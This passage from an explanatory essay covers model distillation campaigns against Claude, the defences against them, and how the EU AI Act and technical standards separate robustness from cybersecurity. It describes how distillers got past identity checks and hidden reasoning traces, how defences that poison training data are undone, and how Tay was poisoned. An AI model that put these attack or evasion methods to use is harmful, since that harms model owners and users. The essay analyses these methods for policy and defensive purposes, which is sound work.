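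Covert distillers also break the provider's terms. OpenAI restricts using its outputs to develop competing models, and Anthropic restricts training competing systems without permission. The developer who distils R1 breaks no such rule, and the one who collects transcripts may never have agreed to any. But if the transcripts are equally good training material, the teacher's owner may lose just as much business to the resulting student, so whether a developer broke the terms is not a measure of the damage.

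The argument that distilled models lose the original's safeguards applies to permitted distillation too. Permission does not put safeguards into a student model, so one distilled openly from R1 could be just as dangerous as one distilled covertly from Claude. The concern about military use also applies whether or not the distillation was permitted. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that Chinese military researchers trained systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. If the worry is what a model can do and who controls it, the remedy should not depend on how its developer obtained the training data.

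Defenders of distillation point out that it is common and lawful, and nobody in the dispute seems to deny this about the technique itself. Anthropic calls it legitimate, and Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat research, told Bloomberg that Anthropic improves its own models this way. The defenders' point is a good defence of both the R1 student and the transcript student, but it does not address a complaint about false accounts, because a developer can apply a lawful method to material obtained by deception.

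Payment can't be what makes distillation acceptable, although defenders can also argue that customers should be free to use answers they paid for. The developer who collects transcripts has paid nothing, yet seems to have done less wrong than a paying customer who hid their identity. The agencies also say Chinese developers bought subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams to save money, so they may have paid much less per answer than the provider intended.

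The charge that AI companies are hypocritical to object to distillation is harder to dismiss. They trained their own models on web pages by people who mostly never gave permission. Developers who train a student model on transcripts use the companies' text in the same way, and a company that objects would have to explain why its own text deserves more protection. The charge is weaker as a defence of the covert campaigns, because the web pages were open to anyone, while Anthropic had refused the developers behind those campaigns access to Claude.

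If Anthropic's account is right, the covert campaigns were attacks on confidentiality, because the developers used deception to get access that the owner had refused and kept finding new routes when it blocked them. Distilling R1 is not an attack, and training on public transcripts is hard to call one. The student models in all three cases may minimise exactly the same loss. The difference is who has a right to use the text, as with the protective rewriting in *TextCloak*.

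### Countermeasures and their cost

Anthropic said in February that it had tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes people had most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Honest students and small companies must now provide more proof before they can use the service. Anthropic said it had also built classifiers to detect distillation patterns in traffic and coordinated accounts, and was sharing technical details with other AI companies and cloud providers.

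These measures did not prevent larger campaigns. The September report covered almost 200 million exchanges in five campaigns (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek*), compared with 16 million in February. The two totals cover different periods, and better detection raises the count, so they don't measure how well the checks work. At its peak, the campaign attributed to Alibaba sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or up to about 850 per account. A daily limit on each account could have slowed it, but would also have slowed any business whose software sends as many requests.

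Traffic classifiers inevitably flag some honest customers. If 1,000 of a provider's million accounts belong to distillers, a classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other accounts will flag 900 distillers and 9,990 honest customers. An honest customer who is blocked can complain. But the US agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers, which an honest customer may never find out about.

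Providers can hide the reasoning trace. Anthropic normally shows users only a summary, which gives a distiller less to train on but also makes it harder for an honest user to see where an answer went wrong. Hiding the trace is a partial barrier at best. Anthropic says that DeepSeek asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers, and Сизов reports that later campaigns got the model to reveal its reasoning directly.

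A provider can also alter its model's output to make it less useful for training, which amounts to poisoning a distiller's dataset. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) tested this on two already capable students, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and both became less accurate when they trained on the rewritten reasoning traces. The method first has the teacher reason properly and then degrades the result. Simply telling the teacher to write traces that would be bad for training hardly worked, as students stayed within 3% of the accuracy they reached with clean traces.

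Rewriting takes extra computation. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (*Antidistillation is Cheap*, 2026) instead change the teacher's internal activations while it writes, which pushes its answer towards a chosen style. The provider can switch styles between requests, so the distiller has no stable pattern to detect. The method consistently made student models worse and added little delay. The provider alters answers only for customers it suspects, so the harm to honest users depends on how often it wrongly suspects them.

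Distillers can also adapt to these defences. The US agencies say that Chinese developers already check the quality of the answers they collect for signs of countermeasures. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that further training can undo the protection. This is plausible because reinforcement learning rewards the student for correct answers, which could correct bad habits it picked up from altered text. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* adds that whether a defence is judged effective can depend on the number of queries and prompts the evaluator allows the attacker.

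None of these measures would stop a developer who trains on public transcripts, unless the provider altered the answers it gives to everyone.

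## How law and standards draw the line

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law on AI systems sold or used in the EU, covers accidental failures and deliberate attacks in separate, neighbouring paragraphs of one article, while international standards tend to group the two. Lawyers disagree about whether the article requires a model's owner to stop others from copying it.

### Two paragraphs of Article 15

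Article 15 applies only to high-risk AI systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that a system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that certain EU safety laws already cover. It can also be high-risk because its maker intends it for a use listed in the Act, such as the administration of justice or access to education.

The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, divides the work as follows:

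| | Paragraph 4 | Paragraph 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the trouble | "Errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its surroundings | "Attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" |
| Required standard | "As resilient as possible" | Resilient, with solutions appropriate to the circumstances and the risks |
| Measures | Technical and organisational, possibly including backups and fail-safe plans | Technical, including ways to prevent, detect and respond to attacks where appropriate |

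Paragraph 5 lists data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with a pretrained component that a developer builds on), adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks. Paragraph 4's reference to the system's environment seems to cover snow on a road sign or a new X-ray machine in a hospital, although the paragraph does not mention distribution shift.

Paragraph 4 also requires the makers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A bank whose model learns only from the loans it approved has this kind of problem. The Act therefore groups at least some shifts that a model causes itself with faults and errors rather than with attacks.

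Paragraph 2 requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness. It does not mention cybersecurity, although "other performance metrics" could include it. The omission makes sense because a fixed benchmark reveals little about adaptive attacks.

Article 15 contains no error rates or thresholds. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) note in *Lost in Vagueness* that it leaves these to technical standards. In July 2026, EU legislators postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because those standards are late. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a listed use and from 2 August 2028 to products and their safety components. A system already on the market by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply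 by 2 August 2030 in any case.

### Accidents that count as cybersecurity

In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) read the two paragraphs as divided by intent, with paragraph 4 (robustness) covering unintentional causes and paragraph 5 (cybersecurity) covering intentional ones.

This reading of Article 15 conflicts with the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, whose definition of cybersecurity covers both accidents and deliberate attacks. Suppose a power cut corrupts the stored parameters of a hospital's image classifier. Protecting the hospital against this is part of cybersecurity under the 2019 Act, but under Article 15 it is part of robustness unless someone cut the power deliberately.

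Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, regulators presume that a system certified under the Cybersecurity Act meets Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them. A certificate could rest largely on tests of accidental data loss, which are poor evidence of resistance to poisoning or adversarial patches. The same tests might be good evidence of robustness, but the presumption doesn't cover robustness.

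The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on products with digital elements, gives manufacturers a second route. The European Parliament and Council confirm that a high-risk system that meets that law's essential requirements also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, again only as far as the product's declaration of conformity covers them. They mention no such route for robustness, so a manufacturer may have to show separately that the system can handle snow, even if existing paperwork covers much of its protection against attackers.

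### How the standards sort failures

The international standards that Tamponi's group reviewed do not follow the Act's division. ISO/IEC 24029-1 describes robustness as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances, and ISO/IEC 25059 lists adversarial data as a threat to robustness alongside unfamiliar data and environmental conditions. A developer who follows these standards might file the results of a patch attack under robustness, while a regulator who follows Nolte and colleagues would look for them under cybersecurity.

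Tamponi and colleagues suggest that developers specify what must stay stable and which disturbances it must withstand. For instance, a car maker could promise that its recogniser will correctly read 95% of stop signs when snow covers a fifth of the sign, and 60% when any patch covers 2% of the image. Each promise implies a test, however it is classified. Which disturbances to include depends on the use. They note that protection against attacks is crucial for a self-driving car but may not matter to an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus. They therefore want general standards to supply shared terms, and separate standards for each field to identify the relevant risks and tests.

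The taxonomy that Vassilev and colleagues wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers only attacks. It treats evasion and poisoning as separate classes and puts model extraction under privacy, along with attacks that reveal a model's training data. Stealing a company's trade secret and exposing a patient's records are therefore in the same class, although the victims are different.

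Vassilev and colleagues are cautious about existing defences. They intend the terms in their NIST guidance to inform later standards and practice guides, so the guidance itself imposes no duties. The National Law Review's *NIST Finalizes Cyber Attack Guidance for Adversarial Machine Learning* notes that it covers managing the consequences of attacks as well as preventing them. An organisation that follows it would still need separate guidance on drift.

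### Whether the Act covers copying

Extraction is clearly a confidentiality attack in NIST's scheme, but whether Article 15 covers it is disputed. Gardhouse and colleagues read the article as governing how a system behaves when someone interferes with it, not as requiring providers to prevent theft or copying. They find that duty in Article 55(1)(d), which requires adequate cybersecurity for a model and its physical infrastructure, but applies only to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the market. If they are right, a company that makes a high-risk road-sign recogniser has no duty under the AI Act to stop a competitor from copying it. Nolte and colleagues, however, read Article 15(5) as covering the theft of a model's parameters.

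The opening of paragraph 5 supports the narrower reading, because copying a recogniser through its answers does not change its use, outputs or performance. The Act's main purpose of protecting safety and fundamental rights also supports it, since a lost trade secret does not by itself endanger the public.

On the other hand, paragraph 5 expressly lists confidentiality attacks. An attack that reveals training data also leaves a model's outputs unchanged, so if the opening words excluded every such attack, the reference to confidentiality would have almost no effect. The broader reading therefore fits the text better, although a court could choose an interpretation in between.

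A confidentiality attack might count only if it is preparation for interference. This would cover an attacker who copies a recogniser to design a patch against it, but not a rival who only wants to sell a cheaper product. However, the two could send identical queries, so a provider with a duty to stop the first would in practice have to guard against both.

Whether model extraction is "unauthorised" may depend on the terms of the contract, because a paying customer has permission to send queries.

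Even Article 55 may not cover every kind of copy. A voluntary code of practice explains how providers can meet the article's requirements, and those who follow the code are presumed to comply. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the code calls for access controls, encryption, hardened interfaces, protection against dishonest staff and simulated attacks. It focuses on unauthorised access to the parameters and on copying them. Recovering the final layer of a language model through its public interface would fit that description, but distillation fits less well because the student model contains none of the teacher's parameters.

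### The case for separate fields

In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) argue for dividing the whole field by intent. They define safety as avoiding unintended harm and security as resilience to intentional attacks. Under these definitions, distribution shift belongs to safety, while poisoning, evasion and extraction belong to security.

They mainly argue that the two problems need different tools, and they illustrate this with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can add a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. Suppose the message is 4, 7, 2 and the checksum is the last digit of the sum, which is 3. If noise turns the 7 into a 1, the sum becomes 7 and no longer matches the checksum. But an attacker who changes the 7 to a 1 can also change the checksum to 7, and the receiver won't notice. To stop the attacker, the sender needs a code that nobody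 can calculate without a secret key.

The keyed code detects noise as well as tampering. Machine learning has no equivalent, since a model with adversarial training can still fail in fog, and one trained to handle blurred images can still fail under attack. The evidence from AI therefore supports using separate tools more strongly than the analogy does.

Lin and colleagues also expect practical benefits from separating safety from security. Funders could see how much money goes to each problem. Regulators could require testing before release to address safety risks, and cybersecurity standards and incident response to address security risks.

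Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, also advise companies to separate security from robustness, but they define security as the infrastructure and processes around a model and robustness as the model's own resistance to attack. Neither definition covers natural shift. "Robustness" therefore excludes attacks in Nolte and colleagues' reading of the AI Act, means only resistance to attacks for Raff's group, and covers both attacks and natural shift in the ISO standards.

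Raff and colleagues argue that most companies should improve security first because robustness is expensive. Like Gilmer's group, they take into account how often attackers are present when comparing an ordinary model with a robust one. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that come from attackers, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. If every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and a mistake costs the same whether or not an attacker caused it, the two models break even when

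z = A · p

If an ordinary model is 95% accurate and attackers are behind 1% of inputs, a robust model is worth having only if it is at least 94.05% accurate. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the same formula, adjusted for that difference, lowers the threshold to about 86.3%. These figures leave out the cost of training, which Raff and colleagues say can be 100 to 1,000 times higher for a robust model.

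In one of their cases, a face-recognition company misconfigured a web service and exposed its code and training data, which would have allowed white-box attacks. A robust model might have limited the damage, but the first remedy was ordinary computer security. Their other suggestions include digitally signing each training example and its label, so that later tampering can be detected, and retraining regularly so that attacks go out of date.

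Their estimates of risk are less convincing. They consider poisoning unrealistic or impractical for a typical company, although lapsed domains can be bought at a low price. They also argue that a model thief would do better to build a model from scratch, although Anthropic has reported campaigns to distil Claude. Signing a training example, like hashing it, does not protect against a picture that was already poisoned when the developer collected it.

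### How companies divide the work

The surveys that Raff and colleagues cite are from 2020 to 2022. In a sample of 28 companies from 11 industries, only six were ready to assign staff to making models robust against attack. Later studies found that most practitioners were unfamiliar with adversarial machine learning. So for many companies at that time, the practical question was whether to make anyone responsible for attacks, more than whether to have one team or two.

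These findings may well be out of date, because language models have since made attacks such as prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model reads) much better known. They also cover only attacks. A company with no specialists in adversarial machine learning might still have data scientists who monitor drift and a security department that protects its servers, with neither responsible for poisoned training data.

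To avoid such gaps, Lin and colleagues recommend mixed teams, a joint incident-response process, and monitoring for both faults and signs of attack, even though their definitions separate the two. Article 9 of the AI Act similarly requires one continuous risk-management system for each high-risk system.

Some checks can help detect both attacks and natural distribution shift. Raff and colleagues recommend that companies label a random sample of a model's predictions by hand to estimate how often attacks occur. The same labels would also show a drop in accuracy caused by a new scanner. A security team that commissioned the labels and looked only for attackers could miss that drop.

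Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations, and Twitter users deliberately taught it to write racist messages. This was poisoning, even though it involved no optimisation. A chatbot that learns this way could also pick up prejudice from people who were not trying to manipulate it. Filtering what it learned would have been a sensible precaution in either case.

### A stop sign with a faded sticker

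Suppose a car fails to stop at a junction because its recogniser classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Investigators find a sticker on the sign, so weathered that they can barely make out the pattern. It may be an old advertisement or the remains of an adversarial patch.

Article 15 would not apply directly to cars, because they have their own approval laws. The AI Act lists those laws in a part of Annex I to which most of the Act does not apply directly. The European Parliament and Council expect the approval laws to eventually include requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15, so the two paragraphs are still a reasonable guide to what a car maker will have to do.

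If the sticker was an advertisement, the failure comes under paragraph 4. Faded stickers are normal on roads, and the recogniser has to be as resilient to them as possible. A regulator could ask whether the maker had tested it on defaced signs and whether the car had any backup, such as a map of known stop signs. Paragraph 5 does not apply in this case, because nobody was trying to alter the recogniser's output.

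A patch would fall under paragraph 5, which names inputs designed to cause a mistake. But the patch may never have worked when it was new, and the recogniser may have misread the sign only after the weather had faded the colours. Both paragraphs would then apply to a single misreading, because someone attempted an attack and an accidental change completed it.

Investigators could print copies of the sticker and test them on several recognisers. If the copies caused far more errors than other stickers of the same size, that would suggest the pattern had been optimised. It would not prove it, since investigators chose this sticker because it had already caused an error. A weak result would not rule out optimisation, because fading might have removed most of the pattern's effect.

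Even when an attack is very effective, an error may be more likely to have an accidental cause. In a hypothetical country, 100 of the 100,000 stickers on stop signs are adversarial patches. The patches fool the recogniser half the time and the other stickers 0.5% of the time, so patches cause 50 misread signs and ordinary stickers about 500. Without further evidence, the chance that a given misread sign carries a patch is about 9%, although a patch is 100 times more likely than another sticker to cause an error.

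A regulator can decide whether the maker met its duties without knowing whether the sticker was an attack. Both paragraphs concern the system's design, which the maker finished before anyone drove past the sign. If the maker tested neither defaced signs nor adversarial patches, it may have breached both duties. If it tested only defaced signs, its protection against attack may be inadequate even if the sticker turns out to be an advertisement.

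The cause does affect how the maker should respond. An attacker may have put patches on other signs, so the maker would need to inspect nearby junctions and warn the police quickly. If the cause was an advertisement, the maker could photograph more faded stickers and retrain the recogniser for the next update. With a 9% chance of an attack, the maker would be wise to start both responses, but this is difficult if the safety and security teams are each waiting for the other to establish whose case it is.
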